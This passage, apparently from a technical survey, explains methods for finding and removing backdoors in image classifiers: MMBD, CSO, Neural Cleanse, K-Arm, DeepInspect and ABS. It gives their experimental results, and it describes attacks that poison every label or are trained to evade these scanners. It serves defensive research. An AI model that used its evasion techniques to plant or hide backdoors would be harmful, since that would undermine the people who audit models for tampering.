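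where g_c(x) is the logit of label c. The search starts from 30 images of random noise, follows the gradient from each one and keeps the best result. The image it finds need not look like anything.

An infected label should have an unusually large margin. Photographs of birds vary in species, angle and lighting, but the attacker's trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned image. Wang, Xiang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to this repeated pattern, raising the target label's logit and lowering the others.

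They give a short argument for a linear model, in which the effects of the image and an added trigger on the logits add up. Suppose the model classifies all its training images correctly with a margin of at least 3. For a clean 7, the logit for "7" must be at least 3 above the logit for "4". If the attacker's trigger turns that image into a 4, the logit for "4" must end up at least 3 above the logit for "7". The trigger alone has therefore shifted the difference by at least 6, twice the margin that an ordinary image needs. This doesn't prove that the infected label has the largest margin, since an uninfected class with strong features may have a margin far above the minimum of 3.

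To decide whether the largest margin is suspicious, they fit a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the margins of all the other labels. If H is the share of that distribution below the largest margin and K is the number of labels, the p-value is

p = 1 − H^(K − 1)

The value p is the chance that at least one of K − 1 ordinary labels would have a margin that large. They report a backdoor when p is below 0.05. With ten labels and H at 0.99, p is 1 − 0.99⁹, or 8.6%, so they would not report one. Unlike the fixed threshold of 2, this test becomes stricter as the number of labels grows.

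On CIFAR-10, Wang, Xiang and colleagues tested ten kinds of attack with 30 models each. MMBD detected between 77% and 100% of the models, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged 13% of clean models. Neural Cleanse detected between 33% and 100%, doing about as well as MMBD against patches but much worse against single-pixel and blended triggers. The Neural Cleanse formula covers the blended trigger but not the single-pixel trigger, which adds to a pixel's brightness instead of replacing it.

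MMBD raises false alarms when one class has far more training images than the rest. If every label is infected, there are no ordinary margins to compare, although a threshold based on clean models of the same kind still works. An attacker who controls training can also defeat MMBD by lowering the target label's margin and raising the others. One model trained this way still had an attack success rate of 96%, but its p-value was 0.34, too high for MMBD to flag it. This training took almost 11 hours for one pass through the data, compared with 35 minutes for all of normal training.

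The argument about repeated patterns also fails for a class whose own images are all very similar. In 2022, Wang, Xiang and colleagues wrote that ruling out such "intrinsic" backdoors was an open problem.

#### Class Subspace Orthogonalization

Yang and colleagues address this with Class Subspace Orthogonalization (CSO). Both its own features and the trigger make an infected label easy to reach, whereas an uninfected label has only its own features. If the search can't use a label's own features, uninfected labels should become much harder to reach, while the search can still reach the infected one through the trigger.

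For example, suppose a linear model has three features: antlers, wings and the trigger. The deer label gives them weights of 5, 0 and 0. The airplane label is infected and gives them weights of 0, 3 and 3. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of the weight vector, which is 5 for deer and √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 for airplane. A defender comparing these scores would wrongly suspect deer. But if the search for each label excludes inputs containing that label's own feature, the highest score falls to 0 for deer and 3 for airplane.

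In a real network, a class's own features aren't so neatly separated. Yang and colleagues estimate them from ten clean images per class, using the network's last convolutional layer. For each class, they learn a mask over that layer's outputs. The network should recognise the class from the outputs the mask keeps, and fail to recognise it from the rest. They then add a penalty to the detector's search when the internal features of the candidate input resemble the class's own. They measure the resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, and they ignore negative values. For MMBD, the search now minimises

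−margin + λ · (average similarity to the class's own features)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The same penalty can be added to Neural Cleanse, which still compares mask sizes afterwards.

They tested ten models of each kind, running each detector five times per model. They kept the number of poisoned images close to the minimum needed for a successful attack, which makes detection harder. The table shows the percentage of correct results on CIFAR-10. For backdoored models, a result is correct only if the detector also names the right target label. "Others kept correct" means that the training set also contained triggered images from other classes with their correct labels.

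| Models | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with CSO | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72 | 70 | 86 | 96 |
| Patch, all source classes | 90 | 100 | 82 | 92 |
| Patch, one source class | 94 | 90 | 66 | 96 |
| Patch, one source class, others kept correct | 48 | 66 | 40 | 70 |
| One pixel, one source class | 78 | 96 | 68 | 100 |
| One pixel, one source class, others kept correct | 10 | 38 | 20 | 94 |

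CSO helped MMBD in every row, most of all against the source-specific single-pixel trigger, and also reduced its false alarms. With CSO, Neural Cleanse detected more backdoors in most cases, but its false-alarm rate on clean CIFAR-10 models barely changed. On a 40-class set of small photographs, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 90% of clean models without CSO and 72% with it. A defender who wants few false alarms would do better with MMBD and CSO, though this combination needs clean images and MMBD alone does not. The combination wrongly flagged 4% of clean CIFAR-10 models when it had ten clean images per class, and 30% when it had one.

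CSO should work less well when the trigger resembles the target class, because the penalty then suppresses the trigger too. Narcissus uses such a trigger, and CSO raised MMBD's detection rate for it from 16% to 56%, well below the rate for most patches. But Yang and colleagues also designed an attack against CSO, blending random pieces of a dog's face into other images to make the model classify them as dogs. MMBD with CSO still detected at least 90% of these backdoors, even when the pieces were clearly visible. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later adapted the penalty to language models.

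## Scanning models with many labels

Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of labels. The YouTube Face model has 1,283 labels, and Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics processor (GPU), for a total of 5.2 hours. A defender looking for a backdoor that affects only one source class has to search ordered pairs of labels instead, and 1,283 labels make 1,644,806 pairs. Nobody has run such a scan, but at 14.6 seconds per pair it would take about 278 days.

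The time per label also depends on the network. YouTube Face uses small images and an eight-layer network, while the two Trojan face-recognition models have 16 layers, take larger images and have 2,622 labels. Wang and colleagues estimate that fully scanning one of these Trojan models could take up to 17 days, or about nine minutes per label. When Liu and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on VGG-Face, the 2,622-label task behind those models, it had not finished after 96 hours. It also timed out on ImageNet, which has 1,000 labels. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* reports a completed ImageNet scan that took 61 hours per model.

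Searching label pairs is slow even for models with far fewer than 1,000 labels. Neural Cleanse could not scan one TrojAI model with 23 labels, or 506 pairs, within 15 hours.

### Stopping most searches early

Wang and colleagues noticed that a search finds a rough trigger in its first few steps and then refines it in the remaining steps. For YouTube Face, they therefore began a search for every label and ranked the labels by mask size after each step. They stopped once more than 50 of the 100 labels with the smallest masks had carried over from one step to the next, ten times in a row. Then they ran the full search for those 100 labels and another 100 chosen at random. The random labels show how large an ordinary mask is, which the defender needs to calculate the anomaly index.

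The first stage took 35 minutes and the second took 44, which cut the scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3. It still found the infected label, with an index of 3.92 compared with 3.91 in the full scan. It wrongly flagged 9 labels instead of 23, but it also fully searched far fewer labels, so there were fewer it could flag.

Early stopping can discard the infected label if its mask shrinks slowly at first. The K-Arm paper shows this happening in a TrojAI model with 14 labels. After ten steps, the infected label's mask was still larger than most of the others, so a scan that kept only the five smallest masks dropped it. Across the training models from four TrojAI rounds, early stopping classified an average of 58% of models correctly, which is little better than guessing because about half of the models had backdoors.

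### Returning to labels that start slowly

K-Arm repeatedly chooses which candidate to search next instead of making a single early cut. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must choose which of K slot machine arms to pull next, knowing only what each has paid so far. Here each arm is a label or a pair of labels, and pulling it means searching until the mask gets smaller or the search reaches its limit of ten passes through the data.

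Every arm gets two such rounds as a warm-up. After that, the program picks an arm at random 30% of the time, and otherwise picks the one with the highest score:

(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + 100,000 / current mask size

The first term is higher when the mask is shrinking quickly, and the second is higher when the mask is small. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, which would penalise fast progress, contrary to its explanation.) Suppose one label's mask shrank from 3,000 to 2,000 in five seconds, and another's from 1,100 to 1,000 in the same time. The first label scores 200 + 50 = 250 and the second 20 + 100 = 120, so the program continues with the first, even though its mask is twice as large. As progress slows, the second term matters more and the program concentrates on the labels with the smallest masks.

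In samples of 100 backdoored models from each TrojAI round, the infected label had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of models after the warm-up. With further searching, this rose to about 90%. In the remaining 10% or so, the infected label never had the smallest mask, so K-Arm can miss backdoors too.

The warm-up still covers every arm, which takes a lot of computation with 1,000 labels. K-Arm therefore adds a pre-screening step that involves no search. It runs the clean images through the model and keeps a label only if its logit is in the top 25% for at least 65% of the images. The reasoning is that poisoned images still contain the ordinary features of their original classes, so a model trained to give them the target label tends to raise that label's score slightly on clean images too. On ImageNet, pre-screening cut the number of labels from 1,000 to 20.

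For pairs, K-Arm can also search in the opposite direction, which the table calls the symmetric version. If two classes look alike, a small change should turn either into the other, whereas a planted backdoor usually works in only one direction. The table lists the average time per ImageNet model and the percentage of models that each method classified correctly.

| Method | Any source class: time | Correct | One source class: time | Correct |
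|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 61 hours | 71% | did not finish | – |
| Early stopping | 12 hours | 64% | 48 hours | 54% |
| ABS | 1.4 hours | 100% | 108 hours | 100% |
| K-Arm | 5.3 hours | 88% | 24 hours | 85% |
| K-Arm, pre-screened | 4 minutes | 100% | 33 minutes | 85% |
| Symmetric K-Arm, pre-screened | – | – | 67 minutes | 100% |

ABS is Liu and colleagues' neuron-guided search. Pre-screened K-Arm was almost a thousand times faster than Neural Cleanse and more accurate, partly because Neural Cleanse's exhaustive search has more chances to find small natural features that look like triggers. But the percentages come from only 14 models in the first comparison and 13 in the second. K-Arm decides whether a model has a backdoor by comparing the smallest mask it finds with a fixed size, 350 for ImageNet. Its designers explored such settings on models they knew to be clean or backdoored,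 and a defender with one suspect model may not have known examples for testing them.

An attacker who knows about the pre-screening can train the model to keep the target label's logit low on clean images. K-Arm's designers tried this on ten CIFAR-10 models. A moderate penalty reduced K-Arm's detection rate from 100% to 70%, and a stronger one reduced it to 40%. But clean accuracy also fell from 80.0% to 71.4% and 65.5% respectively, which a buyer might well notice.

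### One generator for all labels

In *DeepInspect*, Chen, Fu and colleagues replace the separate searches with a single generator network, which takes a label and random noise as input and produces a trigger for that label. During training, the suspect model stays fixed while the generator learns to produce changes that are small, keep the image looking natural and make the model predict the requested label at least 95% of the time. The defender then compares trigger sizes across labels, much as in Neural Cleanse. The method needs no clean images because it first reconstructs substitutes from the suspect model.

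DeepInspect trains a generator, which makes it slower than Neural Cleanse on models with few labels. Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times faster with 10 labels and 1.2 times faster with 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times faster with 1,000 labels and 9.7 times faster with 2,622. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the computation required by every trigger-reconstruction method, including DeepInspect, grows in proportion to the number of classes.

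*DeepInspect* correctly classified all five of its main backdoored models and their clean counterparts. In a harder test on ten-label digit models, one trigger sent images to a randomly chosen label from a set. The method detected the backdoor when the set had three or five labels but missed it when there were seven. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three cases, but Chen, Fu and colleagues had given it the reconstructed images instead of real ones. With clean data, the two methods performed about equally well, so the generator's main advantages are its speed on large label sets and its ability to work without clean images.

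A defender can also avoid searching each label separately by looking for one change to the inputs that causes errors of any kind, as minimax unlearning does. This search isn't tied to any label, so the defender has no per-label results to compare when deciding whether the model has a backdoor.

### Attacks on every label at once

Large label sets also give the attacker more targets. As Wang and colleagues infected more labels in YouTube Face, unrelated triggers became less reliable. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) shows how to target every label by making the triggers share parts.

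Schneider and colleagues start with a public image model and use it to describe each class by 30 features. For each feature, a class gets a 1 if it scores above the average of all classes and a 0 otherwise. They turn the resulting 30 digits into a grid of black and white squares covering 3.8% of the image. Similar classes get similar grids, so a poisoned image of one class also helps the network learn the triggers for others. In one test on ImageNet, they poisoned a single image for each of 100 classes. Attacks on those classes almost always failed at first, but succeeded more than 70% of the time once the other 900 classes contained enough poisoned images.

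With 2,000 poisoned images, or two per class, the attack reached an average success rate of 80.1% across all 1,000 ImageNet labels. Unrelated random triggers managed 0.1% with the same number of images. They then used 12,000 poisoned images on larger label sets:

| Labels | Share of training images poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40% | 99.73% |
| 4,000 | 0.22% | 91.75% |
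| 6,000 | 0.15% | 47.31% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 6,000 labels and the 0.15%, but at that scale the attack succeeds only 47% of the time. That rate would probably still satisfy an attacker, since it applies to any label they choose.

Schneider and colleagues tested the 1,000-label attack against four defences that try to repair the model: fine-tuning on clean images, fine-pruning (which first removes parts of the network that clean images don't activate), Neural Cleanse, and neural attention distillation, which uses a fine-tuned copy of the model to guide the repair. The defender had about 12,800 clean images and could lose at most two percentage points of clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse cut the attack's success rate from 80.1% to 70.1% when the attacker had poisoned 2,000 images, but only from 95.5% to 95.1% with 5,000. The other three defences left it at 70% or higher in the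 first case and above 94% in the second. In a separate test, STRIP, a filter that looks for triggers in individual inputs, raised too many false alarms to be useful.

Neural Cleanse has difficulty here because no label stands out when all of them are infected. Removing one trigger also leaves 999 others. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the defender retrained against reconstructed triggers for all the labels. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor completely when the defender had about 40% of the clean training data, or 512,466 images, but few defenders could check that many.

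### Scanning in 2025 and 2026

Reese and colleagues call trigger reconstruction arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, particularly as models grew, but list the amount of computation it needs among its main weaknesses. The problem was worst for object detectors, which label many boxes in each picture, so the search has many more combinations to try. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, took an average of 50 hours per model when the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN reduced this to a few hundred seconds by choosing a few likely pairs of source and target classes and then dropping unpromising boxes during the search. Its average accuracy was 94%, compared with 61% for scanners adapted from image classification.

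Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) still search label by label in *CLIP-Inspector*, which scans versions of CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them with text. For each label, they look for a faint change to the whole image, using 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a single pass of about 32 steps. Scanning 50 labels took less than an hour, compared with six hours for Neural Cleanse and eight for Tao and colleagues' method. CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of 50 models correctly.

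However, Jindal and colleagues always included the true target among the 50 labels, even for ImageNet, where a real defender would have to consider 1,000. Scanning all 1,000 at the same speed could take up to 20 hours. For models without a fixed label list, *InverTune* (2025) uses the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a substitute.

*Isolate Trigger* (2025) points out that when a model has many labels, a scanner can classify most of them correctly and still miss most of the infected ones, because clean labels are so much more common. Across all of Jindal and colleagues' models, 40 of 2,220 labels were infected, so a scanner that flagged none would have been 98% accurate. Neural Cleanse was 92% accurate and found only 4 of the infected labels.

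### Choosing a scan

With 10 labels, the defender should search all of them. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, Neural Cleanse took between 6 and 23 minutes per model. At that speed, searching all 90 source-target pairs would take between 50 minutes and three and a half hours, so the defender has time to repeat the label searches with different random seeds. Early stopping would save little time and might drop the infected label.

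With 1,000 labels, the choice of method depends on the network. At the YouTube Face speed, a full search takes about four hours and is worth running. For a large ImageNet network, pre-screened K-Arm is a better place to start because it takes minutes, with the symmetric version used for label pairs. If K-Arm finds nothing, pre-screening may have removed the infected label, so a full search is still worthwhile for an important model. The searches for different labels are independent, so eight GPUs could reduce a 61-hour search to about eight hours.

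The largest label set in these timings is VGG-Face's, with 2,622 labels, so a defender with 10,000 has to extrapolate. A full search would take about 41 hours at the YouTube Face speed and 26 days at the ImageNet speed. Searching every pair of labels would take 46 years at the faster speed. Pre-screening is the natural first step. If it kept 2% of labels, as it did on ImageNet, a full search of the remaining 200 would take about 12 hours at the ImageNet speed. The defender should also search any labels where a mistake would be especially harmful, such as people with access to a secure building, and about 100 labels chosen at random. If the random labels also have much smaller masks than those in a clean model of the same design, the attacker may have infected every label.

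## Using internal neurons to guide the search

Neural Cleanse changes an image's pixels and checks the predicted label, and it has to repeat the search for every label. Artificial brain stimulation (ABS) starts with the network's internal neurons instead. It sets one neuron at a time to a range of values and records how the model's outputs change. If a neuron can push every clean image towards the same label, ABS searches for an input change that activates that neuron. Liu and colleagues borrowed the idea from neuroscience, where researchers have applied electric currents to living brains to learn what particular neurons do. Reese and colleagues list neuron-based searches among the forms of trigger reconstruction that TrojAI teams used.

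Liu and colleagues expect a backdoored network to contain one or more neurons that represent the trigger, which they call compromised neurons. A poisoned training picture differs from its clean original only by the trigger, so the network learns the trigger as a very strong feature of the target label. When the activation of a compromised neuron falls in a certain range, the model gives the target label to almost any picture.

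This is also why ABS needs so few clean images, perhaps only one per label. Images of an ordinary class produce activations in scattered regions of the activation space, but the region that activates a backdoor extends across the whole space, so a defender should reach it from any starting image.

### Stimulating one neuron

Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a model that tells airplanes from cars. For a clean picture of an airplane, neuron α has an activation of 20 and the model's output for "car" is 0.1. ABS varies α while holding every other neuron in that layer at its value for this picture, and runs the rest of the network for each value of α. When α reaches 70, the output for "car" peaks at 1.2 and the model classifies the airplane as a car. Varying a neighbouring neuron, β, produces no such peak. Adding the attacker's trigger to the picture has the same effect because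 it raises α from 20 to 70.

The curve that ABS records for each label consists of straight segments. Most of these networks use the ReLU activation function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Apart from ReLU, the layers after α multiply by fixed weights and add the results. As α rises, each neuron in the next layer therefore changes along a straight line, except for a bend where its input crosses zero. Later layers add these bent lines together and can introduce more bends.

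A made-up network with two neurons after α is enough to reproduce the numbers in the example. If x is α's activation, let the two neurons be

γ = max(0, x − 60) and θ = max(0, x − 70)

and let the output for "car" be 0.1 + 0.11γ − 0.22θ. Up to x = 60, both neurons are 0 and the output stays at 0.1. Between 60 and 70 only γ grows, so the output climbs to 0.1 + 1.1 = 1.2. Beyond 70, θ pulls the output down faster than γ pushes it up, and at x = 80 it is back to 0.1.

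There may be far too many bends for a defender to calculate each one exactly. With N neurons in each of k layers, the number of segments in a single curve can grow as Nᵏ, so three layers of 100 neurons could give about a million. Real networks have fewer bends than this worst case, but Liu and colleagues' exact version still took hours to scan a model such as a ResNet, a common type of deep image classifier, so ABS samples the curves instead.

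The sampling starts at the neuron's activation on the clean image and moves up and down from there. Wherever three neighbouring samples are not nearly in a straight line, it adds more samples between them. It stops going up once the slopes for all labels have stayed constant for several samples, after checking with increasingly long steps that they have settled. It stops going down at 0 because ReLU never returns a negative number.

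Sampling can miss a narrow peak. In the example, the samples at 40, 60 and 80 are all 0.1, so the curve looks flat. ABS reduces this risk by sampling different labels' curves at different points. The neurons that bend the "car" curve also feed into the "airplane" output, so the "airplane" curve probably bends in the same places. If ABS happens to sample the "airplane" curve at 70, it finds the bend there and takes extra samples, which also reveal the peak for "car".

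In a convolutional layer, it is less clear what counts as a single neuron, because each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values showing how strongly the filter responds at each position in the picture. Dhonthi, Eiermann and colleagues (2023), in *AGNES*, report that the ABS code sets a whole feature map to the test value. They argue that this change is too strong because no real picture would produce such high values everywhere on the map.

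### Choosing which neurons to pursue

Many neurons can raise some label's output, so ABS ranks them. For each neuron and label, it measures the lift (the peak of the curve minus the label's original output) on every clean image that doesn't belong to the label, and keeps the smallest value. A neuron's score is the difference between its largest and second-largest values across labels.

The table shows how this works for three invented neurons. For each of them, "car" is the most lifted label and "truck" comes second.

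| Neuron responds to | Lift for "car" on a bird | On a frog | On a ship | Smallest lift, "car" | Smallest lift, "truck" | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Wheels | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Shiny metal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

If ABS used the largest lift on any image, it would pick the metal neuron, which hardly affects the bird or the frog. If it used the smallest lift without comparing labels, it would pick the wheel neuron, which represents a feature that cars and trucks share. Liu and colleagues found a real example of the second problem in a CIFAR-10 model, where an ordinary neuron raised two labels by similar amounts and a compromised neuron raised mainly one.

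By default, ABS keeps the ten neurons with the highest scores. Most of them may still be harmless, because ABS sets their activations directly, perhaps to values that no image can produce. In a backdoored digit model, for example, an ordinary neuron and a compromised one had similar curves. Across all the images, including poisoned ones, the ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, and its curve showed no lift at that value. A poisoned image raised the compromised neuron's activation to 10.4.

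### From a neuron to a trigger

ABS tests each candidate by trying to build a trigger for it. It stamps a mask and a pattern onto the clean images, as Neural Cleanse does, but it minimises a different quantity:

w₁ · (change in the layer's other neurons) − w₂ · (activation of the candidate) + w₃ · |m|

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between the terms, and |m| is the size of the mask. A large extra penalty applies if the mask exceeds a limit, which Liu and colleagues set at 6% of the image in most experiments. ABS earlier raised one neuron's activation directly while holding its neighbours fixed. The search now looks for a change to the pixels that has the same effect.

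This is usually impossible for an ordinary neuron. Several neurons respond to the same part of a picture, so a change that excites one also affects the others, and their combined effect may cancel the increase. A compromised neuron is more independent, because the attacker trained it to respond to the trigger in any picture. In one type of CIFAR-10 network, the triggers built for compromised neurons increased their activation by about 102 times its original value, compared with at most 7.6 times for the other candidates. The highest output rose from 10 to 113 with the compromised neurons and from 9 to 18 with the others.

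The formula doesn't include the target label. If a trigger made this way sends new images to one label, that is somewhat better evidence of a backdoor than a high success rate in Neural Cleanse, which optimises for that success directly. But the evidence isn't fully independent, because ABS chose the neuron for its effect on a label. Liu's later code for the TrojAI competition loses some of this advantage because it also rewards a higher output for the target label, a change that improved performance.

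ABS builds each trigger using 30% of the clean images, then tests it on the rest and records the share it redirects as its success rate. ABS compares this rate with those of triggers built for 100 randomly chosen neurons in the same model, and reports a backdoor if the candidate's rate is an outlier. Because ABS compares neurons rather than labels, it can work on a model with only two labels, where the anomaly index always fails.

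### Triggers that are image filters

An attacker can use a photo filter as the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested two Instagram filters. Nashville makes a picture yellowish and increases its contrast, while Gotham turns it into a high-contrast black-and-white image with a bluish tint. A filter changes each picture differently, so one fixed mask and pattern can't describe it.

ABS instead searches for a rule that combines the original pixel values at each position with the maximum, minimum and average values in a small surrounding window to produce new pixel values. It looks for one set of weights for this combination and applies the same weights to every picture. For instance, a rule that averaged each pixel with its surroundings would blur any photograph.

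A filter alters the whole picture, so limiting the mask makes no sense. ABS instead rewards similarity between the original and altered pictures, measured by SSIM, a standard score from −1 to 1. The rest of the search is the same. The method covers only filters that a single step of this kind can imitate, and Liu and colleagues left more complex transformations to later work.

### The original evaluation

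Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, far more than earlier studies had used. They trained 170 of the backdoored models themselves, with nine triggers: five patches, two faint perturbations and two filters. For the patches and filters on the two smaller datasets, they poisoned 1%, 9% or 50% of the training data. The other seven backdoored models came from earlier papers, including *BadNets* and *Neural Cleanse*. The team gave ABS one clean image per label in every test.

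The table compares the success rates of the triggers that ABS built. For clean models, it gives the highest rate, because one convincing false trigger is enough to cause a false alarm.

| Task | Clean models | Highest rate, clean | Backdoored models | Lowest rate reported, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 80% | 92 | 90% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 60 | 65% | 70 | 93% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 20% | 9 | 90% |
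| VGG-Face | 1 | 10% | 2 | 100% |
| Age recognition | 1 | 38% | 1 | 100% |
| Traffic-sign detection (USTS) | 1 | 5% | 3 | 77% |

The two groups don't overlap on any task, but on CIFAR-10 they nearly do. With ten clean images, the difference between 80% and 90% is about one image. Few clean models scored that high, and in some of those that did, ABS had found deer antlers. Four of the six tasks had only one clean model, so the results for those four tasks provide almost no evidence about false alarms.

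On CIFAR-10, ABS scored between 98% and 100% on patch and perturbation triggers, depending on the network, while Neural Cleanse scored between 60% and 73% even with the full training set. On filter triggers, ABS scored 97% or 98%. Neural Cleanse scored at most 33%, as expected given that it cannot represent a filter.

These scores measure different things. The Neural Cleanse scores are the share of backdoored models in which it named the true target label, while the ABS scores are the average success rate of the reconstructed triggers. If ABS built triggers that worked on 90% of images in every model, it would score 90%, however many of the models it then flagged. The ABS scores also leave out false alarms.

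Trigger size also affects detection. Most triggers covered about 6% of the image, roughly an 8 × 8 square on CIFAR-10. In one CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse detected every backdoor with a trigger of up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. Liu and colleagues tried different settings to improve its results when it had ten images. On the same type of network, one change raised its detection rate for patches and perturbations from 27% to 60%, but reduced the share of clean models it passed from 100% to 72%.

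In the main tests, the mask limit for ABS was also 6% of the image. This suited the triggers, but a real defender wouldn't know what limit to choose. When the real trigger covered 14% of the image, the trigger reconstructed under that limit worked on only 33% of images. Raising the limit to 25% brought the success rate to 100% for every trigger size tested, but a higher limit also allows larger natural features.

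The running time of ABS depends mainly on the number of neurons, not the number of labels. Neural Cleanse had timed out on a VGG-Face model that ABS scanned in about five hours. ABS spent all but five minutes of that time stimulating neurons.

Two smaller experiments tested ABS under harder conditions. In the first, Liu and colleagues had no clean images, so they used each model to generate an artificial picture for each label. ABS still found triggers with success rates of at least 80% in 20 of 23 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. In the second, they scanned 30 age and gender classifiers from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. In one age model, ABS found a small pattern that made the model classify 88% of 1,000 test pictures as people aged 25 to 32. The highest rate in the other 14 age models was 57%. Liu and colleagues called the model with the 88% rate suspicious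 or at least faulty, but they could not check whether someone had planted a backdoor in it.

### Later tests

ABS did much worse on TrojAI models. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* reports that ABS averaged 69% accuracy over the first four rounds, where about half the models had backdoors. Liu was a joint first author of that paper, so the low accuracy is unlikely to come from careless use of an unfamiliar tool. In one of the backdoored models, the neuron that carried the backdoor ranked 134th in the stimulation test, and ABS missed it because it built triggers only for the top ten.

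The larger problem was false alarms. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) ran ABS on models from TrojAI's second round, where polygon triggers covered 85 to 3,200 pixels. With a mask limit of 900 pixels, ABS detected 254 of 276 models with polygon triggers but also flagged 218 of 552 clean models. With a limit of 3,200 pixels, it flagged more than 400 clean models. Many of the models had pairs of classes so alike that the natural difference between them was as small as a trigger.

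In the fourth round, which supplied only two to five clean images per class, ABS flagged 355 of 504 clean models when searching for polygon triggers. Liu, Shen and colleagues blame accidental patterns, which also mislead Neural Cleanse when it has few images. The claim that one image per label is enough therefore holds for the original test models but not for these. A defender who has more images should use them. Liu notes that even on CIFAR-10, 50 images give more stable results than 10.

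Dhonthi and colleagues retested ABS on traffic signs with partly transparent patches. They also tested a modified version that groups neurons with similar activations and stimulates one neuron from each group. Across 35 combinations of network and trigger, ABS failed to find a working trigger in 7 cases and the modified version failed in 2. Grouping also saved time on fully connected networks, which have no feature maps, but on convolutional networks it usually took more time than it saved.

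### When one neuron isn't enough

ABS assumes that stimulating a single neuron is enough to reveal the backdoor, that each target label has only one trigger, and that the trigger works on pictures of any class.

The assumption about single neurons held in all of Liu and colleagues' original models. ABS typically found between two and eight compromised neurons in each model, and a trigger built for any one of them worked. Building a trigger for all of them together gave no visible improvement. Xu and colleagues (2025) provide some independent support in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. They measured how strongly individual neurons reacted to the triggers of 12 common attacks and found that a few neurons reacted much more than the rest.

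Liu and colleagues tested a backdoor that depends on the source class, but not one that needs a combination of triggers. They used a CIFAR-10 model with ten triggers, each of which made the model label images of one class as the next. ABS needed five extra images per label because a trigger for horses has no effect on a picture of a frog. It found nine of the ten backdoors, missing the one from horse to ship. But in a clean model, ABS also found a false trigger for the deer label with a success rate of 100%, so the defender couldn't have told the two models apart by their highest scores. ABS also ranks neurons by their smallest lift across images, so a neuron that affects only one class gets a low score unless the defender examines each class separately.

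An attacker who knows about ABS can try to avoid leaving any prominent neuron. Liu and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, each of which added a term to the training loss:

- keep the activations within each layer similar to one another;
- keep the average difference between activations on clean and triggered images small;
- keep the largest such difference small.

Liu and colleagues trained models of three designs on CIFAR-10, generally strengthening the added term until clean accuracy had fallen by about three percentage points. The attack success rate was still 100%. ABS detected all of these models, but only when it built triggers for the top 40 neurons instead of the top 10. They don't report how many clean models this larger search would flag, and each extra candidate gives it another chance to find a natural feature instead of a backdoor trigger.

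Liu also helped develop a stronger attack. *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator network that makes any picture look as if it was taken at sunset. A model trained on such pictures may learn only to associate a purplish tint with the target label, and ABS can reconstruct that tint as a simple filter. The researchers therefore retrained each model repeatedly until it stopped responding to such simple cues and the backdoor depended on more complex features spread over more neurons. ABS detected five of their nine models before this retraining and none afterwards. Because it missed four even before the retraining, part of its failure comes from the trigger itself, which is more complex than the filters ABS can represent.

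Xu and colleagues spread the backdoor more directly, by weakening the most suspicious neurons throughout training. They did not test ABS, but on CIFAR-10 their attack still had an average success rate of between 87% and 93%, depending on how much data they had poisoned, against four defences that remove neurons linked to backdoors. Such a model has few unusual neurons for a defence to find. ABS could stimulate groups of neurons instead, but a layer of 1,000 neurons contains almost 500,000 pairs, and Liu and colleagues had no good way to choose which to try.

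### What the defender does with the trigger

ABS detects a backdoor and reconstructs a trigger, but it doesn't repair the model. The defender can use the trigger for unlearning, as with one from Neural Cleanse. If the trigger is a filter, the defender applies it to whole pictures instead of stamping a patch on them. Xu and colleagues call this combination of reconstruction and unlearning the traditional approach, and warn that the recovered trigger isn't guaranteed to be the real one. ABS often builds working triggers for several neurons in the same model, so the defender can include all of them in the retraining.

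## Retraining the model against the reconstructed trigger

Once the defender has a reconstructed trigger, from whatever search, unlearning reverses the attacker's training by pairing triggered images with their correct labels.

### The recipe

Wang and colleagues take a random 10% of the original training images, all of them clean, and stamp the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of that sample. They leave every label unchanged and train the model for one pass through the whole sample.

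The traffic-sign task has 35,288 training images, so the sample contains about 3,529, of which about 706 carry the trigger. A stop sign with the reconstructed square is labeled as a stop sign, even if the attacker's target is a speed limit. The other 2,823 images have no trigger and help keep the model accurate on ordinary signs. The original training went through all 35,288 images ten times, so the repair processes about a hundredth as many images. For PubFig, which has few training images, Wang and colleagues used all of them.

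The correct labels on the triggered images matter. A common alternative, gradient ascent, keeps the attacker's label on these images and trains the model not to predict it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026), which studies text classifiers, explains why this can move the trigger's effect to another label. Suppose the model gives a triggered stop sign a probability of 97% for speed limit, 2% for yield and 1% for stop. The table shows how strongly each method pushes each of the three logits up or down at the first step.

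| Label | Probability now | Gradient ascent on "speed limit" | Training on "stop" |
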